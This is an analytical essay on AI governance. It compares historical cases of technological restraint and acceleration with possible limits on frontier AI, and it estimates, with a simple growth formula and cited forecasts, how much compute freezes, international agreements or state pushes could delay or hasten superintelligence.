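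Governments report their own production, but scientists can check those reports independently by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Another team traced about half of the rise, or a little more, to eastern China, and emissions fell again soon afterwards. The cheating went unnoticed for years, but this delay was tolerable because the ozone layer recovers over decades.

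Under the original 1987 terms of the Montreal Protocol, chlorine in the upper atmosphere would have kept rising. The best estimate of what would have happened with no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals comes from Paul Newman and colleagues, who calculated in 2009 that two thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. Researchers now expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by around 2040.

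Money mattered as much as science in limiting CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, earned only about 2% of its revenue from them. It had dropped its research on substitutes around 1980 because nobody would pay more for them, but in 1986 it said it could have some ready in about five years if regulation created a market. The prospect of limits gave companies a reason to develop substitutes, which they could then sell, so governments could act before substitutes existed.

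### Three crash programmes

| Project | Cost | From start to result | Date expected at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion today | October 1941 to July 1945 | A British committee thought in 1941 that a bomb might be ready by the end of 1943 |
| Apollo | About $26 billion, or at least $250 billion today | May 1961 to July 1969 | NASA's earlier plan put a landing after 1970 |
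| Operation Warp Speed | About $18 billion by late 2020 | May to December 2020 | Anthony Fauci, the leading US infectious disease official, said in March 2020 that a vaccine would take 12 to 18 months |

Each project saved time partly by overlapping steps that careful managers would do in sequence. Groves built plants for several ways of making bomb material before he knew which would work. NASA tested the whole Saturn V rocket at once instead of stage by stage. Warp Speed paid companies to manufacture vaccines before trials had shown they worked, knowing it might have to throw some away. Overlapping steps is expensive, and the time saved can't exceed the length of the steps that overlap.

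No historian has produced a sound estimate of how much the Manhattan Project sped up the arrival of the atomic bomb, but Britain's program allows a rough comparison. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952, using scientists who had worked on the American bomb. If the United States had waited until the war ended and then worked at the British pace, it would have had a bomb in about May 1951, almost six years later than it did. America was far richer than Britain, which would have shortened the delay, but it would have started without knowing that a bomb could work, which would have lengthened it.

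The Manhattan Project also sped up nuclear work in other countries. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki led the Soviet Union to accelerate its programme and Britain to restart one. Secrecy didn't preserve the American lead for long. Hatz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who has studied the period, expects key ideas in AI to leak at a similar rate even under security like Los Alamos's, leaving whoever is ahead little time for safety work.

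It barely makes sense to estimate how much Kennedy sped up the first Moon landing. Judging by NASA's earlier plan, he brought it forward by at least a year or so, but such plans often slip. Without the race against the Soviet Union, the landing might have come decades later or not at all, since no other country has yet landed people on the Moon and no one has been back since 1972.

The vaccine case has the best evidence and perhaps the smallest effect. The first authorisation came three to nine months earlier than Fauci had estimated. Some of that was luck, since the method behind the leading vaccines was nearly ready and high infection rates made trials quick. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech were authorised first without American development money, although they had a $1.95 billion advance order. Moderna, which took the development money, followed a week later. The programme probably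 sped up the supply of doses more than it sped up the first working vaccine. Economists have mostly estimated the value of each month saved, and there is no settled figure for how many months the programme saved.

### The conditions for restraint

| Attempt | Could others see violations? | Few suppliers? | Was there a substitute? | Did the parties share a view of the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
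| Baruch Plan | Poorly | The US thought so, wrongly | No | No |
| 1963 test ban | Yes, through fallout | Yes, three main powers | Yes, underground tests | Largely |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Mostly, with inspectors | Yes | Partly, through allies' protection | Yes, between the superpowers |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | No | Yes, nuclear weapons | Not enough to stop Moscow |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes, though slowly | Yes | Yes, new chemicals | Yes, increasingly |
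| A halt to superintelligence | Data centres yes, their work less so | Yes for chips, no for copied software | Partly, existing and specialised AI | Not yet |

Large data centres are about as visible as anything on this list, but inspectors would also need to know what the machines are being used for. In the late 1970s the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, and Soviet negotiators wanted to include the American Space Shuttle, since a craft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one. Neither side found a way to check the difference without exposing other secrets, and the talks failed. Data centres present both problems. Their chips can switch between training AI and serving customers, and inspections could expose the secrets of those customers, who include banks, hospitals and armies. Inspectors at a nuclear plant learn much less about the rest of a country's economy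 or armed forces. These problems are a good reason to develop the sealed rooms and random checks that verification researchers propose for AI.

AI chips come from a small number of suppliers, as CFCs did, whereas thousands of laboratories could grow anthrax. The similarity to CFCs ends once a model has been trained, because anyone who steals it can copy it endlessly, while a banned stock of uranium or CFCs stays where it is or runs down. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Limits on suppliers can therefore slow the development of new models much more effectively than they can withdraw existing ones.

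The biggest difference is commercial value. DuPont could give up 2% of its revenue and sell the replacement, whereas frontier AI is almost the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Governments could reduce the loss by letting them keep selling existing models. Drug discovery and other specialised AI might also meet some of the demand for more general systems. But if superintelligence is worth what investors hope, no product on the market is a full substitute for it.

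People agreed on the danger of fallout and ozone loss after they had seen some of the damage. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that everyone knew what an atomic bomb had done to two cities, while a future technology may not cause visible harm before governments have to act. They also note that additional nuclear weapons add less to a country's security once it can reliably strike back, and that AI has no obvious plateau like this. The superpowers accepted limits when more bombs would have added little to their security. The hardest obstacle for leaders may be that a government that stops short of superintelligence gives up something it may still expect to be decisive.

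A technology is also easier to restrict when there is a clear line between having it and not having it. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and that even an old one transforms its position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually. An AI treaty therefore has to set a limit somewhere along a range of capabilities, whereas a nuclear treaty can simply ban the bomb.

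Governments can speed up a technology more easily when the goal is well defined. Engineers knew what counted as an atomic explosion, a Moon landing or a vaccine that prevents disease, so managers could tell which work was on the critical path. Nobody has a comparable specification for superintelligence, although developers have tests that show whether a model has improved, and adding compute and improving algorithms has worked so far. A national AI project could pay for more compute and more research on algorithms. But the Manhattan Project and NASA paid for things that no company would have built at the time, while AI companies already spend more in a year than Apollo cost in total.

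### Technologies that nobody finished

Most restraint on technology has happened without a treaty. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, describes dozens of cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped plans to scatter radioactive dust as a weapon. England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. Maas also thinks early choices about computer hardware may have held back neural networks, the basis of today's AI, by decades. If so, governments and companies may already have unintentionally delayed superintelligence by more than any policy now under discussion would.

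Katja Grace, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), similarly argues that valuable technologies can be held back. She says that American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed some 500,000 people a year. She adds that countries have largely left human genetic engineering alone without an explicit agreement, even though it could make them more competitive. Her examples are evidence against the belief that every profitable technology is unstoppable. But in none of them were several companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars in a race to finish the technology.

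Maas is cautious about applying this history to AI. He finds that states abandoned technologies more easily when development was long and uncertain and earned no money along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. AI, however, earns money at every step and has many owners. Of these conditions, perhaps only public opinion has moved towards restraint since he wrote, as American polls on data centres suggest.

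Maas put his collection at about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need study. It also shows how much the choice of examples matters. People remember arms races better than weapons that nobody built, so a list of famous cases makes restraint look rarer than it is. A list of abandoned projects makes restraint look more common than it is, because it includes projects such as nuclear-powered aircraft, which were heavy, costly and dangerous. Dropping them doesn't show that a government could give up a technology it found useful.

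The five past attempts in the table are too few to show which conditions matter. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, of which five cases can cover at most five. The cases also aren't independent, since three concern nuclear weapons and the same two governments appear in all five. The test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol largely achieved their aims, but even if restraint worked only a third of the time, five randomly chosen attempts would have about a 21% chance of including at least three successes. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Baruch episode as a single observation that one large shock could have changed. They recommend studying its leaders' reasoning rather than relying on its outcome, and that approach is probably right for all five cases.

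Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. Ten states have built a bomb, so roughly 70% of the programmes stopped short. That is a good record for non-proliferation, but it would be a failure for superintelligence, where the first finished project could be the one that matters. A closer precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers gave up most of their defences against each other's missiles before either had built a system that worked well. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States left on six months' notice.

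## How many years a limit on AI development could buy

Historians can seldom say how many years a treaty delayed a technology, because few people at the time had forecast its arrival. Frontier AI is a little easier to study. Both the compute that developers use and the efficiency of their methods have grown fairly steadily for years, so forecasters can estimate how long a delay would result if governments stopped one of these trends. The calculation is simple, but changing a single growth rate within its plausible range can cut the estimated delay from eight years to seven months.

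### A formula for the delay

Suppose that superintelligence needs *K* orders of magnitude, or tenfold steps, more effective compute than today's best models. Physical compute adds *c* orders of magnitude a year and better algorithms add *a*, so superintelligence arrives in *K*/(*c* + *a*) years. If governments freeze compute at its present level, only the algorithms improve, and it arrives in *K*/*a* years. The delay is the difference:

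*K*/*a* − *K*/(*a* + *c*) = *Kc* / (*a*(*a* + *c*))

For example, if *K* is 3.5, superintelligence needs about 3,000 times today's effective compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, *c* is about 0.70 and *a* is about 0.48. Superintelligence then arrives in 3.0 years, at the end of 2029, close to the 2030 date that *AI 2040* gives for a world without a slowdown. If compute is frozen, it takes 7.3 years. If a shortage of chips also makes researchers improve their algorithms only half as fast, it takes 14.7 years.

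Faster algorithmic progress makes the delay much shorter. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year instead of threefold, superintelligence arrives in 2.4 years on the present trend and 4.5 years with compute frozen, a delay of 2.1 years.

The delay also equals the time left on the present trend multiplied by *c*/*a*. In the threefold case that ratio is about 1.5, so a freeze delays superintelligence by roughly a year and a half for every year that remained. A later freeze therefore produces a shorter delay. If governments froze compute a year from now rather than today, superintelligence would arrive in 5.9 years instead of 7.3.

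Nobody knows how much effective compute superintelligence needs, and the value of 3.5 only reproduces a common forecast date. Doubling that value doubles the delay. If superintelligence depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, the formula can't predict when it will arrive.

The length of the delay also depends on what a government limits. A cap on the size of a single training run leaves companies free to use their spare chips for experiments, which could make algorithms improve faster. A limit on all the chips used for research would slow both the growth of training runs and the improvement of algorithms.

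Most AI laws are far milder. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for example, mostly require large developers to test their models and disclose their safety policies. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimates that such rules add about 1% to the cost of training and that the next round might add another 1%. If a company got 2% less training out of its chips, superintelligence would arrive less than three days later by this formula.

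### How fast compute and algorithms are growing

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated 5 November), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That rate may not last, because the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only by a factor of 2.5 a year. Developers can sustain fivefold growth only by training for longer or using a larger share of their chips for training. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that they could do this for another year or two. It also assumed that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's stock of compute adds a year to the time needed to obtain more.

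Spending has not slowed yet. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) lists a November finding that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Since a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year, the two companies' computing power is probably growing 4.5-fold to 6-fold a year, though much of it serves customers rather than training. If growth in training compute slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which chip sales are growing, superintelligence would arrive in 4.0 years in the illustrative case, and a freeze would add 3.3 years instead of a little over four.

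Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of threefold to fourfold a year, including a guess of about fourfold by Amodei in 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a different kind of data and gets 3.5-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many tests into one scale and finds sixfold progress a year, or about ninefold among models with the best algorithms of their time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay that reviews this work, gives a best guess of tenfold a year.

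| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range | Delay from freezing compute, if *K* = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times | 1.9 to 37 | 3.6 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, all models | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 2.1 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, best algorithms only | 9 times | 3 to 40 | 1.6 years |
| Epoch AI's essay | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 1.4 years |

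The ranges matter more than the central figures. A freeze would delay progress by 8.1 years at twofold growth and by about seven months at fiftyfold growth. At the bottom of the *Rosetta Stone* range, algorithms aren't improving, so a freeze would stop progress indefinitely.

Epoch AI's essay explains why the estimates are so poor. Developers seldom disclose how much compute they used, tests become too easy within a few years, and none of the estimates fully captures the later stages of training, where much of the recent improvement has come from. One common method compares models of equal ability to see how quickly the compute behind them falls. Because there are so few models to compare, it sometimes produces absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold gain in a year.

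Some of the highest figures, such as the one in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, also measure how fast the computing power needed to reproduce an existing model's ability falls. Reproducing an ability is easier than reaching a new one, partly because a developer can train on the stronger model's answers. One reader thought the estimate too high but agreed that threefold was too low. The catch-up rate is the right one for judging hidden projects. If it is 60-fold a year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need 100 in under 14 months, compared with about four years at a threefold rate.

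### Whether algorithms slow down when compute does

Whether scarce compute would really halve the rate of algorithmic progress depends on where the gains come from.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes experiments suggesting that much of the measured algorithmic progress is a by-product of building bigger models. In a small training run of 10¹⁵ FLOP, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design, the LSTM, to get the same result. In a run 30 times larger, it needed 26 times less. The researchers calculate that most of the progress from 2017 to 2023 came from two changes whose benefit grows with scale: the switch to transformers and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. If they are right, a freeze on compute would also stop these gains from growing.

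The evidence is thin, though. The largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the results are extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger. In its essay, Epoch AI also says that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and it attributes the improvement mainly to better data. Companies could keep improving their data during a freeze, and many already use AI to write it.

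Research also needs more chips each year. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half needed no more than eight H100s, but the compute used to develop an innovation, where it wasn't negligible, grew about 2.5 times a year. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s, so a cap that would have had little effect on past research might matter a good deal by then. Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failures and later tests at full scale, so research may need more chips than he estimated. But researchers with fewer chips would use them more carefully.

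Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly argues that language models would keep improving under even the strictest hardware controls. Both findings are consistent with progress slowing by half. That seems a reasonable middle estimate for a limit on all research chips, but it is probably too optimistic for a cap on training runs alone.

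### A study of slower growth

Whitfill and colleagues have done the most direct work on what happens when growth in compute slows. They forecast the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR had found that the time horizon for software tasks at a 50% success rate doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

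The model assumes that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Researchers improve efficiency by running experiments, which take compute, and new ideas may get harder to find. Under these assumptions, efficiency soon grows at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of compute. The horizon and compute both grew at constant rates over those six years, so the horizon's growth rate must be proportional to that of compute. If compute grows half as fast, the horizon does too, and every remaining milestone takes twice as long to reach.

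This effect is much stronger than in the simple formula. With *K* at 3.5 and algorithms improving threefold, halving only the growth of compute pushes superintelligence from 3.0 years away to 4.2. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, superintelligence is 6.0 years away.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the theory on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use the same methods but different amounts of compute, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. The horizon rose with compute at nearly the same rate in both families, as the theory predicts, although gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers don't consider two families decisive.

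The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. Under that projection, an AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than it would if the past trend continued. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they require falls in the years of slower growth. When the researchers assumed that extra compute brings diminishing gains, the delay in reaching week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

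These delays come from a company running short of money and machines, but a government could cause the same slowdown by law. The dates are outdated, because METR has since measured much faster growth. If that pace continues, AI will pass some of these milestones before compute growth slows, so a slowdown starting in 2028 will delay them less or not at all.

Their main model leaves out researchers and treats chips as the only limit on new ideas. In an appendix they add researchers, using estimates for OpenAI, and find that halving the growth of compute would slow the horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%. The same figures can be used to estimate roughly what a complete freeze on compute would do. If OpenAI's staff kept growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow by a factor of only about 1.35 a year. Gaining 3.5 orders of magnitude at that rate would take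 27 years, or somewhat less because progress would slow gradually. That is nearly four times as long as the basic formula gives, mostly because the two calculations make different assumptions about how much algorithms depend on chips.

### AI that speeds up its own research

All of these figures are based on people doing the research. If AI systems do it, a company can add researchers without hiring anyone, and better algorithms let it run more of those systems on the same chips.

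Suppose, as a moderate case, that help from AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, so that efficiency grows ninefold a year instead of threefold. Superintelligence then arrives in 2.1 years if compute keeps growing on trend and in 3.7 years if compute is frozen, so the freeze delays it by about a year and a half. This case has some empirical support, since METR found that development at Anthropic now runs roughly twice as fast as before.

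In the extreme case, a freeze would gain almost no time. If doubling the total research effort so far more than doubles efficiency, each improvement lets automated researchers find the next one sooner, and progress can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI's essay reports that published estimates fall on both sides of this threshold. It argues that assuming slow software progress makes the estimates too low, while ignoring how many past gains came from bigger training runs makes them too high. The essay leans against such acceleration, but still gives about a 15% chance to roughly five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. At that pace, automated researchers would cover the 3.5 orders of magnitude in about eight months without new chips.

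Whitfill and colleagues explicitly assume that this won't happen, so the long delays they estimate apply only until AI can do most of the research itself. A limit on compute would delay progress much more before that point than after it.

This is also why Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, wants governments to prevent anyone from training models that can automate AI research. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so a limit on large clusters no longer contains such a model once it exists. He cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3 to 60 times a year and concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. By the formula, a compute freeze would buy less than seven months at the top of that range, which fits his conclusion, but over four years at the bottom,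 so his conclusion is cautious rather than a central estimate.

### What piles up during a halt

A five-year halt may not delay superintelligence by a full five years, because of overhang. The table applies a five-year ban on frontier training to the illustrative case, in which superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 3.0 years.

| What continues during the halt | Orders of magnitude gained by its end | Superintelligence arrives after | Delay |
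|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 8.0 years | 5.0 years |
| Algorithms improve at half speed | 1.2 | 7.0 years | 4.0 years |
| Algorithms improve at half speed and chip stocks grow 2.5 times a year | 3.2 | 5.3 years | 2.3 years |

If factories keep making chips during a pause, developers can use the stockpile to catch up once it ends, and more than half of the time gained is lost. The superpowers' moratorium on nuclear tests had a similar flaw. A ban on new data centres would preserve more of the delay. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so compute would stay scarce for some time after the ban ended.

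This problem is severe in *AI 2040*, which lets compute keep growing, partly so that AI can spread its benefits and help with safety research. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that the deal would hold back software from about 2030 while total compute grew a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

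The figure of less than a day is hard to believe because some steps take a fixed amount of time, as one reader pointed out in the discussion under *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. If researchers must wait a week to see whether an attempt worked, more chips won't shorten the week. But an explosion that lasted two months instead of a year would still leave governments in a bad position, so the objection to Plan A holds even if the figure is wrong.

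Kokotajlo accepts the underlying point, saying in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a race that resumed after a failed deal might start with 10 or even 100 times as much compute. Plan A's Mutually Assured Compute Destruction is meant to remove that extra compute by blowing it up, but new algorithms would remain.

### What one country can buy alone

The AI Futures Project estimates that a limit imposed by the United States alone could delay AI development by at most about a year, the time China would need to catch up. Leaks could shorten that year. The group says American companies are far from able to keep out a foreign intelligence service, so China might obtain a superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. It therefore thinks a slowdown spent on better security might leave the United States with a larger lead at the most important levels of AI capability.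 A country outside any agreement could also start from downloadable models if it had the chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) reports that the best of these is only six to seven months behind the closed models in cyber tests.

To use the year, the group would reserve at least 70% of compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors can't easily tell safety research from work on capabilities, so companies would have to publish the results of everything they ran on the safety share, and most of the code. A company that used that share to improve its models would pay for the chips, but its competitors would get the benefits too. The safety minimum might begin at 5% and rise to 25% once the rules were working. Companies would also agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data, since either would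 let them develop new models with compute that counted as customer service.

The AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety work would still help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. If a company now uses half its chips for research, cutting that to an effective 10% is a fivefold reduction. In the simple formula, this causes a delay of about seven months, and the delay grows once running fewer experiments slows the company's progress on algorithms. But the cut happens only once, and research compute then grows again along with the company's total stock, so a government that wanted a longer delay would have to keep raising the floors. The group suggests adjusting them as auditors measure what the models can do.

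Its alternative is to let only models that finished training at least nine months earlier assist AI research, a much longer wait than Amodei's 60 to 90 days. The rule has little effect while models help only modestly, but a large effect when they improve quickly. Under Kokotajlo's August assumptions about uplift, a nine-month-old model would speed up engineers by a factor of 1.3 today, compared with 2 for the newest models. When the newest models gave an uplift of 20, nine-month-old ones would give about 6.5. The rule might be easier to pass because people who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly would expect it to have little effect.

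The AI Futures Project prefers to gain time late, when AI is more dangerous and more useful for safety research. It says that fixed shares of compute mostly gain time at lower levels of capability. The age limit does better on this measure but would require auditors to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, whereas the floors would require them to check how companies allocate their chips.

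These comparisons come from the group's forecasting model, run with the median assumptions of Kokotajlo or Lifland. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the group says only some of the model's parameters rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The estimate that China would need a year is also a judgement. The group describes the whole set of proposals as tentative and says they took less than a week's work.

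### What an agreement can buy

If the same limit binds all the leading countries, no one else is close enough behind to overtake them. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could add years of delay, and potentially decades. *AI 2040*, the project's most detailed version of such an agreement, has a delay of ten years. Thomas Larsen, one of its writers, told Axios' *First look* that this would spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

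The length of that ten-year delay is a political choice rather than the result of a growth rate, as long as the agreement holds and hidden projects stay small. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, explains that the governments almost completely stop AI from getting smarter around 2035, when it matches top human experts, and in 2040 hand over control to AI systems they trust. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the pause can continue indefinitely if researchers still don't know how to make superintelligence safe.

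Some readers doubt that the limit could hold for so long. One commenter on Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* expected superintelligence within a few years of such a plan starting, arguing that the world couldn't run millions of expert-level AI systems for years without somebody producing it. This seems the most serious objection to the scenario's dates, because the plan gives the world a huge supply of capable researchers and relies on inspectors to stop them from doing one kind of research.

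A stricter limit on chips would avoid that. Someone who had worked on the scenario proposed, in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, heavily restricting the supply of compute and letting algorithms continue to improve more slowly. He thought this would buy 15 to 30 years in many cases. With *K* at 3.5, that requires algorithmic progress to slow from 3 times a year to between 1.3 and 1.6 times. The figure of 1.35 derived from Whitfill and colleagues' appendix is within that range, so his estimate is possible if research depends on chips as heavily as they assume. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, the same policy would buy a little over four years.

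The value of the delay also depends on how likely it is. Rodriguez and Cox report that the scenario's writers give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance. At those odds, a ten-year delay is worth between six months and two years on average, and less after accounting for the chance that the deal collapses halfway.

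## How much time a government push could save

A government that wants superintelligence sooner can add to compute and algorithmic progress, the same two trends that a limit would slow. But it can change the timeline less than a limit could, because companies already spend enormous sums on both. A halt can last as long as the governments behind it keep cooperating, while a push can't save more than the time remaining, which is about three years in the illustrative case.

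### The means of speeding up

| Measure | What it adds to | How soon it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Grants, loans and tax breaks | The chips developers can afford | Months, while suppliers fill the orders |
| Faster permits and power | The chips developers can switch on | Months with gas turbines on site, around five years for the largest power plants |
| Chip factories | The world's supply of chips | Four years or more |
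| Pooled compute and data | The share of existing chips behind one model | Weeks to months |
| Visas | Researchers, and so algorithmic progress | Months |
| Purchase commitments | Revenue that developers can reinvest | About a year |
| Removal of rules | Time and money now spent on compliance | Days to months |

The slowest of these measures matter only if superintelligence is far off. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and reached volume production there in late 2024, with help from American subsidies. A factory announced today that took as long would reach volume production in mid-2031, a year and a half after superintelligence arrives in the illustrative case.

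Some of the quick measures would have tiny effects. Repealing laws like California's SB 53 would save less than three days, going by the earlier estimate of the delay they cause. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but SpaceX's AI business, which now includes xAI, took in $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue surges 161% to $14.6 billion in Q3*. Easing visa rules could do more, since frontier research depends on a small workforce that includes many foreigners. But in September 2025 the US government put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions, the usual route for skilled workers.

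Faster permits and power connections look more promising. In a siting model from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, a one-year delay costs an American data centre more than a doubling of its electricity price would. Losing typical state tax incentives costs about 60% as much as the delay, and moderate tariffs on servers cost about a third as much. Computing equipment makes up most of a data centre's cost and is priced roughly the same everywhere, so subsidies have to be very large to change where or whether companies build.

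The Institute for Progress (2025), which works on innovation policy, proposed "Special Compute Zones" for AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. The government would exempt some early work there from environmental review, lend money for new power plants, and use the Defense Production Act to give these projects priority for gas turbines and transformers. In return, companies would have to protect their models against foreign intelligence services.

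### What a one-off boost saves

If a government multiplies the leading developer's compute by *m* once and growth then continues at its old rates, the boost saves log₁₀ *m* / (*c* + *a*) years, in the notation of the earlier model. With compute growing fivefold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, so the government would have to multiply compute by 15 to save one year.

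| Compute multiplied by | Basic case | If algorithmic progress depends heavily on compute | If AI helps efficiency grow ninefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.8 months | 1.4 months | 0.6 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 5 | 7 months | 12 months | 5 months |
| 10 | 10 months | 17 months | 7 months |

The third column uses Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that more compute eventually brings proportionally better methods, so the saving is log₁₀ *m* / *c*. This is an upper estimate, because researchers need time to turn extra experiments into better methods. The last column shows that a push saves less time when progress is already fast.

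A government could also try to permanently raise the growth rate of training compute. If compute grew tenfold a year instead of fivefold, superintelligence would arrive about 7 months sooner. By then the developer would need roughly five times as much compute as on the old trend, so this would take no less compute than a fivefold boost at the start.

### When money can't buy more chips

All of these savings assume that a government can get the extra compute. In late 2026 developers struggle to find it at any price. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, NVDA Jump Overnight* reports that Elon Musk wanted to move some of SpaceX's customer work onto rented chips to free its own for training, but found none of the main types available. He said that old H100s now rent for more than they did when new. Musk rents out computing power and benefits from talk of a shortage, but there is other evidence of one.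 Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

If governments and companies together doubled their spending on chips but factories could raise output by only 20%, most of the new money would go into higher prices. Compute would also rise by only 20%, which would save a little under a month, instead of the three months saved by doubling it. A government could still speed up a favoured developer by outbidding everyone else, but the developers who lost out would slow down.

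Electricity causes a similar problem. Musk said in October that power generation, cooling and related equipment were holding SpaceX back more than chip supply was, according to BNT's *Спейсекс" може да задмине "Гугъл" по мощности за AI за 18 месеца*. A government would save more time here by getting turbines to a site than by paying for chips that have no power to run on.

But money could become the scarce input again. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon, Google and Meta had a combined free cash flow of negative $45.2 billion in the third quarter. The largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their results. In Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs*, Musk says lenders have largely stopped funding companies without substantial income from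 outside AI data centres.

If investors pulled back and training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, superintelligence would arrive in 4.0 years instead of 3.0. A government that fully replaced the missing money would save that year, more than a tenfold boost saves in the basic case. It would probably have to find hundreds of billions of dollars when a falling stock market had made AI companies unpopular. Still, rescuing the industry from a bust may be the most effective use of public money for a government that wants superintelligence sooner.

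### The largest training run a state could manage

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. Berg and Ho (2025) estimated what such a project could do in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for Epoch AI. They assumed that the government would merge private AI resources and spend about $244 billion a year, which is 0.8% of GDP, the peak share that went to NASA during Apollo.

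One estimate is that a government push could make possible a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's and 500 times the largest when the estimate was made. It is based on two calculations. In the first, spending $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going to hardware and chips improving by 30% a year, would buy enough compute for 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. The second projects Nvidia's sales to American buyers, which gives about 27 million H100-equivalents and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Pooling those chips would need no new public money, because companies were already expected to buy them.

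Berg and Ho calculated that those chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They thought the government could get this from 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity already planned for 2027, by using the Defense Production Act to give the project priority. Their estimate of the power needed is probably too low, because it assumes that chips training a model at 40% of their peak speed draw only 40% of their rated power, and they usually draw far more. At full power the project would need about 18 gigawatts, twice the planned gas capacity.

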